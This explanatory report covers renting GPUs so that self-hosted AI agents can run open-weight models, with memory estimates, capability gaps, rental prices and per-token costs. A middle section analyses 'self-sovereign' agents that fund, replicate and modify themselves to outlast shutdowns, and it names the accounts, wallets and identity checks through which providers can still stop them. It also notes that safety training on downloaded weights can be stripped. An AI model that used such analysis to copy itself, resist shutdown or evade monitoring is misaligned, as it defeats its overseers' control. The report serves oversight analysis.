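# Rented GPUs and GPU marketplaces as a fallback for self-hosted AI agents

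## What changes when an operator rents a GPU instead of calling a hosted model

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model, carries out the steps the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back until the task ends. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it. Many operators use a model through an API host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access over the internet. API hosts sometimes turn customers away. An operator who loses access can keep an agent going by renting a computer with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which large models run), copying a downloadable model onto it, and running the model there. Such an agent is called self-hosted, as is one that runs on hardware the operator owns.

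The fallback depends on open-weight models. A current model's weights, or parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, whereas developers of closed models keep them private. "Open" means less here than it does for ordinary software. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, though an operator doesn't need that account just to run the model.

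API hosts charge by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word, while companies that rent out GPUs charge for time, whether or not the model is producing anything. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of one API host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The same model is often available both ways. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that it would sell its newest model through its own API and publish the full weights within two weeks.

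### Who rents out the machines

For that money, the customer gets a GPU instance, which is a computer, or an isolated part of one, with one or more GPUs. The renter chooses the software that runs on it. Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, offer GPU instances alongside hundreds of other services. Specialist clouds, also called neoclouds, mainly rent out GPUs, which they run in data centres.

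The machines on a GPU marketplace belong to many independent owners, called hosts, who range from a person with one gaming PC to a certified data centre. Here, "host" on its own means a machine's owner, not an API host. The host installs the drivers, sets the price and commits to keeping the machine online until a stated date. The marketplace company lists the offer, handles the payment and keeps the renter's account, but the rental contract is between the renter and the host.

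| Supplier | Owns the machine | Runs the platform | Holds the customer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler |
| Specialist cloud | Usually the specialist cloud | The specialist cloud | The specialist cloud |
| GPU marketplace | An independent host | The marketplace company | The marketplace company |

The last row matters for oversight because, on a marketplace, one party has physical control of the hardware and another knows the customer. On at least one large marketplace, a host has no established way even to message the renter. Many suppliers also sell spot instances, which are cheaper rentals that they may take back at short notice. On a marketplace, this can happen because another renter bids more.

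### One request, two routes

Suppose an operator asks an agent to find out why a website has become slow. The agent's program builds a request containing the task, a list of the tools the agent can use, and a record of what has happened so far.

If the operator uses an API host, the program sends this request over the internet with a key that identifies the operator's account. The API host checks the key, may screen the text, runs the model, counts the tokens and charges the account. It then returns the model's answer, which may be an instruction to read the server's error log. The program reads the log and sends its contents in the next request. A long task repeats this loop many times, and by the end the API host has received nearly everything the agent read and every step it decided on.

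On a rented instance, the operator has already copied the weights from a public repository and started a serving program, such as the free and widely used vLLM, which loads the model and waits for requests. The agent then sends the same request in the same format, but to the operator's own instance. The sample code in vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running Moonshot AI's earlier flagship, addresses the request to "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, and sets the account key to "EMPTY" because there is no account to check. The agent receives the answer, reads the log, and continues its loop as before.

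When an operator rents a GPU, no API host runs the model on the operator's behalf, so no company receives the requests in the course of its business, counts the tokens or can decline to answer. The GPU supplier provides the hardware, power and network connection, bills by the hour and can switch the machine off, but it has no part in producing the answers.

Several safety measures depend on the model being hosted behind an API. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Monitoring, automatic filters and bans on individual users all require control over access to the model, and nobody has that control over a copy on someone else's machine. A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often reverse that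 training easily. In AISI's tests of recent open-weight models, safeguards were barely an obstacle. Developers also cannot recall copies of an open model after publication, though they can withdraw a closed one.

### How much hardware a model needs

A GPU has to hold the model in its own fast memory, and this decides what an operator must rent. The estimate is simple:

memory needed ≈ (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory

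Developers usually train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, in one byte (8-bit) or half a byte (4-bit), but loses some accuracy. The working memory is mostly a cache of intermediate results for every token the model has read, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of each task and the number of tasks running at once. Agents need a lot of memory for it because their records get long.

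Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27.78 billion parameters, according to the model card *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*. They take up 55.56 GB at two bytes each, about 28 GB at one byte, and about 14 GB at half a byte (4 bits). Real 4-bit files are larger than that because their makers leave the most sensitive parts uncompressed. For example, the version that bernhardbrieger describes in *Qwen3.8-27B-GPTQ-Int4* takes up 19.54 GB.

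A model of this class needs one or two GPUs. For the previous model of the same size, vLLM's *Qwen3.6 27B* lists one GPU at 8-bit and two at 16-bit, although the 16-bit weights also fit on a single H200, a common data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory. Consumer cards also work if the model is compressed enough. The 4-bit file leaves about 12 GB free for working memory on a 32 GB gaming card, and the model card *Qwen3.8-27B · INT8 W8A16 · BF16 MTP* records an 8-bit version running on two RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020, with the model's full context of 262,144 tokens. A hobbyist host on a marketplace could own machines like these.

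Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it divides most of its parameters into groups ("experts") and uses only a few of them for any one token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, which gives about 104 billion active parameters. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to be loaded in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would fill 5.6 TB. Moonshot AI publishes them in a 4-bit format, which should take 1.4 TB, but Hyperstack, a specialist cloud, measured the download at 1.56 TB. That is roughly 4.5 bits per parameter, partly because the format stores a shared scaling number with each block of parameters.

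The weights take up 1.56 TB and an H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the weights alone need twelve GPUs. GPU servers usually hold eight, so in practice an operator needs sixteen, in two linked servers. A user who posted a deployment report on Moonshot AI's page for the model ran it on this hardware. Each GPU held about 103 GB of weights and 8 GB of cache. The cache had room for about 309,000 tokens across all requests, less than a third of the model's million-token context. When the same user tried different serving software, a loading fault pushed the weights to 130 GB per GPU, which left too little memory for the cache. For newer GPUs with about twice the memory, vLLM lists a minimum of eight.

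Kimi K3.1 Pro, the further-trained successor from autumn 2026, has the same number of parameters and so needs about the same amount of memory for its weights. An operator who wants to run a model of this size needs a supplier with well-connected multi-GPU servers, which rules out the gaming PCs offered on the marketplaces.

### What the fallback can run

An operator who was already using an open-weight model through an API host can keep using the same weights. An operator who was using a closed model has to switch to a less capable open-weight model, and a larger gap in capability makes the fallback less useful.

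AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It gave models 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated company networks. It then identified the earlier closed model that had done about as well. On the short exercises, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore puts the gap at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and it warns against applying any of these figures to other abilities.

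Two closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI's measurement does not show how soon open-weight models will follow. Later results suggest they had not done so by the summer. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI carried out with its US counterpart, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models and was 6 to 7 months behind. For misuse, the practical gap may be smaller than in these comparisons, because the joint assessment tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer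 cannot do.

The lag is shorter on general ability. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best public closed model from 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The general lag in days between open and closed models is a poor guide to any particular use, because the gap varies widely by task. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR collected Moonshot AI's benchmark results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). On a test of agents working at a command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a test that asks for entire programs to be rebuilt, it scored 31.5 against 65.0 for the closed model in the comparison. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity material from the training data before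 releasing the weights, and the model's score on the company's own test of exploit-writing fell from 90.5% to 81.0%.

These figures describe the largest open-weight models, which fill a rack of data-centre GPUs. An operator who can afford only one GPU gets something like Qwen3.8-27B. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) that this model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on some tests of coding and computer use. Those scores came mainly from Alibaba, the model's developer, so they are better evidence that small models have become useful for agents than that they match any particular closed model.

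### Why operators rent, and how to compare the routes

Most reasons for renting a GPU are unrelated to being refused elsewhere, so a supplier that sees a customer start an open-weight model learns very little about that customer's intentions. A hospital or law firm may want to keep its records away from a model company. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, and AISI says some of its own safety research does too. Other operators want a custom model for a task or language that no API host serves; Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori. Some want a model that no company can alter or retire. Paying by the hour makes most sense for a business with steady, heavy use, which can keep a rented GPU busy around the clock.

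Renting a GPU can be compared with calling a hosted model on cost, identity checks and visibility. For rented GPUs, the cost of getting the same work done depends on utilisation, the share of paid GPU time in which the GPU does useful work. Identity checks are what a provider requires before it will sell. In the stricter ones, called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the provider verifies who the customer is, usually against identity or company documents. Visibility is how much a provider can learn about the work running on its machines. An API host handles the text of every request, whereas a GPU supplier would have to look inside the instance. Confidential computing hardware can prevent that by encrypting the workload even while it runs.

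How easily an operator can be cut off depends on how quickly a provider can end the service and how quickly the operator can start again somewhere else. An operator who keeps a copy of the weights can load it onto any other machine that is large enough. In the sixteen-GPU deployment of Kimi K3, with the weights already in storage, the model was working 13 minutes after launch.

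## Theoretical models of an agent that pays for its own computers

So far, a person or company has paid for the machine. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running by earning and spending money, without continuing human involvement. The agent still pursues a goal that its developer set, such as making a profit or staying in operation. In April 2026, they acknowledged that no agent yet met the full definition, but argued that one could soon.

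### Four levels of independence

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, computers and money from a human sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and earn at least as much as it spends | The provider shuts down its machine or closes its account |
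| 3. Replicating | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Shutdowns outpace new copies |
| 4. Self-modifying | Also test and install changes to its own code and strategy | No single provider or administrator |

An ordinary agent on a rented GPU is at level 1, however capable its model. Qu and colleagues identify a weakness at level 2, where even a well-funded agent still depends on one provider's machine or on one account that required an identity check. If the provider ends the service, the agent stops even though it still has money.

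In theory, replication should remove this weakness at level 3, because the agent can then lose any one machine and keep running. But this works only if the copies don't all depend on the same account. If ten instances share one account, the provider can close them all with a single decision, so the agent is about as exposed as it was at level 2.

### The break-even condition for one GPU

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

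expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

On a rented GPU, the hourly rent covers inference (the cost of running the model) and most of the cloud cost. Retries, the work wasted on failed attempts, don't add to the rent, but they use up hours the agent could have spent earning money.

At $2.73 an hour, one GPU costs about $1,966 for a 30-day month (720 hours). The agent has to earn that much to cover the GPU, not counting outside tools or transaction fees.

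One agent in the paper published more than 2,000 blog posts and, by its builder's account, made about $200 in a week. At that rate it would earn roughly $857 in 30 days, less than half the rent. That would just cover the cost of running MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model for which Qu and colleagues quote one dollar an hour, or $720 a month.

### What agents can earn

For broader evidence, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best score the paper cites is 2.5%.

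That figure is out of date. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a closed model. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newer model of that name, which is also closed, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models account for only part of the rise up to July, because the testers also gave agents a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work.

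Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page of the company that runs the test with the Center, gives a median project price of $200 and a mean of $632.60. With these prices, it is possible to estimate how many projects an agent would have to attempt each month to pay for one GPU:

| Success rate | Attempts needed at $200 each | Attempts needed at $632.60 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best score cited in the paper) | 394 | 125 |
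| 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 63 | 20 |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 24 | 8 |

The estimate assumes that clients keep offering work at human prices, that they pay only for work they accept, and that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. Under those assumptions, the amount of work an agent must do to earn a month's rent has gone from nearly unachievable to plausible.

An agent could use these closed models only through an API host, so the table shows what an open-weight model would have to match. The strongest open-weight models need more than one GPU. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, lists GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would need three H200s. The sixteen-GPU deployment of Kimi K3 would cost about $31,450 a month at the same hourly price. An agent would need 50 accepted projects at the mean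 price to pay for it, or about 315 attempts at a 15.8% success rate.

Neither Scale Labs' July leaderboard, which had fifteen entries, nor Anthropic's comparison includes an open-weight model. The nearest substitute is AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with large collections of files. Artificial Analysis reported in July that Kimi K3 came second on it, with a rating of 1543 against 1574 for Claude Fable 5. This is weak evidence about freelance earnings, because a model can do well on AA-Briefcase and much worse on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a later version of AA-Briefcase, but Opus 5.5 scored about half as much on the Remote Labor Index.

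Another rough guide is Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models lag closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. If the same lag applied to freelance work, the best open-weight models would now perform about as well as closed models did in the summer, when Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. But the lag could be longer on freelance projects, which often involve video or 3D design, so the true figure could be well below 15.8%.

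Even a high score would not show that an agent makes a profit. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At a 15.8% success rate and the mean price, an attempt earns about $100 on average, so an agent that always spent its full allowance would lose money. Qu and colleagues list the lack of tests that measure revenue and cost together among the main gaps in the evidence. Scale Labs defines measures of dollars earned and costs saved, but its leaderboard ranks agents only by the share of projects completed.

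The test also starts after the agent has the job, so the agent doesn't have to find customers or agree on a price. It doesn't have to collect payment either, and the test's designers left out projects that require direct contact with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

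In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested more of the process by running six agents for about twelve weeks, each with a fixed monthly budget, and treating running out of money as death. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking every five minutes and going back to sleep. Platforms blocked the agents' attempts to make money, and login failures increased as budgets fell. The project recorded a first outside payment, but the paper describes the run as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

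### The persistence condition

At level 3, Qu and colleagues replace survival of one machine with survival of a family of copies. Their condition is that new copies start faster than others shut them down:

rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) develops a similar idea into a population model. In its simplest version, each of N agents tries to add more agents during a fixed period. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the N agents disappear. The expected change is N(κq − μ), so the population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. For example, if 5% of agents disappear each day and a successful attempt adds one agent, each agent needs a better than 5% daily chance of adding another. An agent counts only once it is running and can help add more, so weights saved on a disk do not count.

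Crawley and Tanaka mainly study agents that break into computers, and they offer a conceptual framework, not a forecast. In a second version of the model, agents that work together become more likely to succeed as their numbers grow. A small group may then die out while a larger group of equally capable agents expands. The model assumes that computers and credentials don't run short. For agents that rent, money would run short first, because each extra one-GPU copy adds $1,966 to the monthly bill.

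Both models compare average rates of gain and loss, which is enough only if shutdowns are independent. For example, if an agent runs on three servers and each has an independent 5% chance of being shut down on a given day, the chance that all three shut down that day is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

Suppose the three servers share an account, marketplace or payment method, and a problem there has a 1% daily chance of shutting them all down. The agent is then 80 times as likely to lose all three to that problem as to independent failures on the same day. If it replaces lost servers every day, its chance of losing all three at once within 30 days is about 0.4% with independent failures alone, but at least 26% with the shared cause. Adding servers on the same account does not reduce the 1% daily risk.

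The persistence condition largely does not capture this danger. With independent failures, the agent loses an average of 0.15 servers a day, and the shared cause raises this only to about 0.18. An agent that starts one new server every five days, or 0.2 a day, meets the condition in both cases. With the shared cause, however, it can still expect to lose all its servers at once after about 100 days, leaving no copy to start another. These percentages are illustrative, not measurements of any provider.

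Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting the loss rate vary with the size of the population, since larger groups may be easier to detect. That would not capture the effect of a shared account, which makes losses happen together even if the average rate stays the same.

Qu and colleagues identify one shared point of control, the wallet. If all copies use a wallet that the developer set up, the developer can withdraw the money and leave them unable to pay for computers. In another arrangement, each copy keeps its own operating money and sends part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect these two designs to appear before fully independent wallets because the developer earns money from both.

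### A human who rents and an agent that rents for itself

The two conditions apply to an agent that has to survive alone. A human operator who rents a GPU faces different obstacles:

| Obstacle | Human operator | Agent renting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | Can pay from other income and run at a loss | Has to cover them from what it earns or already holds |
| Identity checks | Can show documents, but the provider then knows who they are | Has no legal identity of its own |
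| Payment | Can use a bank account or card | Needs a supplier that takes cryptocurrency, or a human's account |
| Loss of every server | Can start again from saved weights | Has no running copy left to start again |

For a human operator, the break-even condition is whether the agent's work is worth the rent. A company, a hobbyist or a criminal group may be willing to pay for an agent that earns nothing, so human operators may use the fallback even if agents can't earn enough to cover their own rent.

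Many real arrangements would fall in between, where a human opens the accounts and an agent spends the money. Masumori and colleagues created accounts for their agents and repaired failures, because an agent cannot obtain an identity, a wallet or legal standing on its own. Qu and colleagues see wallets as less of an obstacle, since anyone who holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can use it, and some model services and clouds already accept cryptocurrency. An agent with a wallet can pay without a bank, but it still has to pass a provider's identity check.

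*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) is about agents that go on earning and spending after their owners die. Some use secure hardware to create keys that nobody can extract, not even the person who launched them. If the owner has died, an identity check done at sign-up would identify someone who can no longer be asked to stop the agent.

### Objections to the model

The strongest objection that Qu and colleagues discuss is that agents cannot earn enough. They accept this for the near term, but reply that costs are falling and that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or for part of the time. An agent that worked part of the time could save on rent by giving up its GPU between jobs, but it would then need another program, running elsewhere, to rent the next one.

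Others doubt that developers would build agents they cannot control. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent's independence protects its developer's income against account suspensions and changes in platform policy, and that some people will release agents as experiments. *On the loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that discusses the paper's concept, describes people its writer has met, some of them well resourced, who say they intend to do this.

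The paper argues that cloud companies and governments can affect how common self-sovereign agents are but cannot rule them out, because the agents can spread across providers and countries. Similarly, it argues that legal liability deters only people whom the law can find and who care about the risk. It answers the objection that such agents would be too rare to matter by noting that early malware was rare too. These replies support the claim that some self-sovereign agents could exist, but they do not show that many would, or that any would last long. Identity checks and account closures have the most effect on how many exist and how long they last.

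The essay in Hyperdimensional accepts that self-sovereign agents are coming and treats running costs as the only limit built into the technology. Its author expects competition between agents to push the price of online gig work down until it barely covers those costs, in which case the project prices used above would be too high. Some agents would then turn to crime for better returns. The author opposes a complete ban, arguing that it would push lawful agents into crime as well, and instead proposes permanent identifiers for agents and their users. The proposal would also rule out anonymous cloud accounts with access to large-scale computing, which would reinforce the dependence on identity-checked accounts that Qu and colleagues describe at level 2.

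## Price records and speed tests: what self-hosting costs

The cost of self-hosting depends on the rental price of a GPU and on how many tokens it produces in an hour. The break-even estimates above used $2.73 an hour. That is close to what renters were paying in October 2026 for an H100, Nvidia's 2022 data-centre GPU and the one most price records cover. In November, the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.92 an hour across all suppliers but $1.79 on one marketplace.

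### The shortage of early 2026

Companies rent most GPUs on contracts of six months or longer, at prices they negotiate privately. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks those prices by surveying more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers every month and checking their answers against actual transactions. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. Both figures are midpoints, and the middle half of the prices reported in March ran from $2.00 to $2.70. SemiAnalysis sells this data and arranges some rentals, so it has first-hand knowledge of the market but also a stake in it.

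By March, availability was often a bigger obstacle than price. On-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, had sold out for every type of GPU, and renters were keeping what they had. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none at all. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before late summer, and some renters were subletting parts of their clusters. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand to coding agents, open-weight models, and image and video generation. A steep rise in memory prices also made new servers more expensive and delayed some of them.

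This kind of shortage is a serious problem for the fallback, because an operator who has just lost access to an API host wants a machine immediately, perhaps for only a few weeks, and rentals of that kind had sold out.

An ordinary price index can stay nearly flat during a GPU shortage. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of prices from hyperscalers, specialist clouds and marketplaces. For the H100, this average was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, even though contract prices had jumped and on-demand machines had run out. This happens because providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed for months. When demand rises, the machines fill up first and the price changes later, if at all.

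### Advertised prices in November 2026

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* collects the prices that 75 providers advertise. For each GPU, it takes the median price at each provider and then the median across providers. It excludes negotiated contracts.

| GPU | Median on-demand price per hour | Listings marked as available |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | $0.48 | 57% |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | $0.72 | 35% |
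| H100 | $3.92 | 30% |
| B200 (newer data-centre GPU) | $7.99 | 15% |
| B300 (newer still) | $9.32 | 10% |

The availability column is a rough guide because it counts catalogue entries rather than machines and treats listings of unknown status as unavailable. Still, the GPUs that can run the largest models were the most expensive and the hardest to find in stock.

Since October 2024, the median rental price for the newest group of GPUs has risen from $2.12 to $5.45, while the median for those from before 2020 has fallen from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the middle group, which includes the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The jump in the newest group overstates how much any one GPU's price rose. The group has only four GPUs, and two of them, the RTX 5090 and the B300, were not yet on sale in October 2024. The $5.45 is the midpoint between the price of the B200 and that of an AMD chip at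 $2.92, so no GPU in the group rents for about that price.

Sarı compared spot and on-demand prices for the same GPU at the same provider and found a median spot discount of about 46% for the two newer groups of GPUs and 60% for the oldest. An agent can tolerate spot interruptions if its records are stored elsewhere, but its operator has to pay for the time it takes to reload the model.

### Why the prices differ

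A one-year contract costs less per hour than on-demand rental because the renter takes on the risk that the machine will sit idle. SemiAnalysis also assumes in its contract prices that the renter pays a quarter of the total in advance. The provider gets a guaranteed income, which it can borrow against to buy more hardware. An on-demand customer can leave after an hour, so the provider charges more to cover the hours when nobody is renting.

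Advertised prices also differ from what people pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual H100 rentals at specialist clouds, which stood at $2.74 an hour, with the median of 36 advertised rates, which was $3.53. A provider can advertise a price for months without renting anything at that price, and it still counts towards the median.

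The going market rate can also be higher than the advertised median. Sarı's median for the H200 was $4.61 in November, but later that month Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave the market rate as $6.53. One likely reason is that cheap listings with no machines available still lower the advertised median, so in a tight market an operator may find that the cheapest options are out of stock.

Prices on some marketplaces are low partly because a host who has already paid for a gaming PC earns more by renting it out cheaply than by leaving it idle, and doesn't have to pay for a certified data centre or a sales team. But the listed machines also vary in network speed, memory and reliability. Even for a single GPU model, the H200, on-demand listings in November ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

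### From shortage to resale

Rents rose again in late summer. On Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity, the H100 reached $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Companies that could not get enough newer chips were turning to the H100.

The market began to loosen in November. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's newer GPUs from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. By the end of the month, according to Parekh, Ornn's price for the B300 was 24% below its October peak, and its prices for the H200 and B200 were 16% and 9% below their early-November peaks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*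 described a sudden surplus of servers.

Some of the surplus comes from AI start-ups that rented too much compute and were quietly looking for other customers to take it, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, adds that multi-year contract prices have fallen considerably, but cites several index companies whose rental prices were fairly steady in early December. These accounts are compatible because prices had risen so far before they fell. The B200 still cost 48% more at the end of November than in late August. The indices also rely mostly on specialist clouds, so they are a weak guide to hyperscalers' prices.

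Getting a GPU at short notice is therefore easier in December 2026 than it was in March, though not cheap. Resale also adds a company between the cloud company and the user. When a start-up sublets servers it rents, the cloud company that owns them has a contract with the start-up and may know nothing about the people using them.

### From hourly price to cost per token

With an hourly price and a speed, it is possible to calculate the cost of tokens:

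cost per million tokens = (hourly price × number of GPUs) ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000)

For example, eight GPUs at $2.73 each cost $21.84 an hour. At 2,000 tokens a second, they produce 7.2 million tokens an hour, for about $3 per million. At 100 tokens a second, the same $21.84 buys only 0.36 million tokens, for about $61 per million.

The faster speed is realistic for a busy server. *Blackwell Dominates*, from the GPU rental company CloudRift, reports 2,329 tokens a second on eight H100s running a 480-billion-parameter coding model, with long inputs and equally long answers. At $2.73 an hour per GPU, that comes to $2.61 per million output tokens. The slower speed is closer to what one agent gets with the machine to itself.

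### Measured speeds for a small and a large model

SemiAnalysis also runs a public speed test called InferenceX. It loads open-weight models onto GPUs, increases the number of simultaneous users, and records the total tokens per second and the speed each user gets. One workload consists of single chat requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Another, AgentX, replays long coding-agent sessions.

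SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* covers a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model is no longer among the best of its size, but it fits on one H100 and has a published API price for comparison. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* covers a large model that needs at least eight B300 GPUs. In both tests, each user received 50 tokens a second.

| | gpt-oss-120b on H100 | Kimi K3 on B300 |
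|---|---|---|
| Workload | Single chat requests | Long coding-agent sessions |
| Date of tests | March to May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Input and output tokens per second, per GPU | 8,973 | 6,083 |
| Cost per million tokens at SemiAnalysis's hyperscaler price | $0.036 | $0.10 |
| Cost per million tokens at the November on-demand median | $0.12 | $0.43 |

The last two rows differ because SemiAnalysis's headline figures use a hyperscaler's cost of owning a GPU, $1.17 an hour for an H100 and $2.26 for a B300. A small customer who rents on demand pays three to four times as much. SemiAnalysis also gives a retail price of $3.00 for the B300, which is less than a third of the November median.

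The table makes Kimi K3 look surprisingly cheap for its size, mainly because of the workload. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, more than 95% of the input in AgentX is text that the server has already processed and cached. Cached text takes very little computation but still counts towards the token total. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* shows how large this effect can be. Qwen3.5 on B300s costs $0.036 per million tokens on chat requests and $0.014 on agent sessions.

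On the same workload, larger models cost much more to run. SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on H100* reports 1,141 tokens a second per GPU for a 428-billion-parameter model on the chat workload, about an eighth of gpt-oss-120b's speed. At the November median price, this works out to $0.95 per million tokens.

Speeds from different sources are hard to compare because some count every token and others count only output. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a newer small model with 176 billion parameters, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B* lists 72,091 tokens a second on a single B300. Helix's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next on RTX PRO 6000* reports 3,340 generated tokens a second on eight workstation GPUs, with up to 64 requests at once. Better hardware explains part of the difference, but the cached input in SemiAnalysis' count probably explains much more. CloudRift's *GPU Benchmarks for LLM Inference*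 lists this type of workstation GPU at $1.20 an hour. At that price, the Helix machine would cost $9.60 an hour, or $0.80 per million output tokens at the measured speed.

GPUs with a low hourly price can also cost more per token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* estimates that Kimi K3 costs $4.85 per million tokens on H200s and well under ten cents on the newest Nvidia racks at the same speed per user, though the racks cost less than twice as much per GPU-hour. The $4.85 is based on a hyperscaler's cost of ownership, and it rises to about $18 at the November median price for H200s. The H200 result is the same at every speed shown, which suggests that it comes from very few measurements, so the exact ratio is doubtful. But an operator who rents sixteen H200s for Kimi K3 because they are cheaper by the hour will probably pay more per token.

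### What an API host charges for the same work

API hosts normally charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, because a GPU can process a long input in parallel but has to generate the answer one token at a time. Many hosts also discount cached input. Comparison sites often merge these prices into one blended price. One blend that CoreWeave describes weights cached input, new input and output in a 7:2:1 ratio.

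Clarifai's *Artificial Analysis Benchmarks on GPT-OSS-120B* gives a blended price of $0.16 per million tokens for Clarifai's API. Comparing this with a rented GPU requires separate prices for input and output. If we assume that the blend counts three input tokens for every output token, and that output costs four times as much as input, the price would be about $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.37 per million output tokens.

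At 8,973 tokens a second, a full H100 on the chat workload processes 28.7 million input tokens and 3.6 million output tokens in an hour. At the split prices, an API host would charge:

input: 28.7 × $0.091 = $2.63
output: 3.6 × $0.366 = $1.31
total: $3.94

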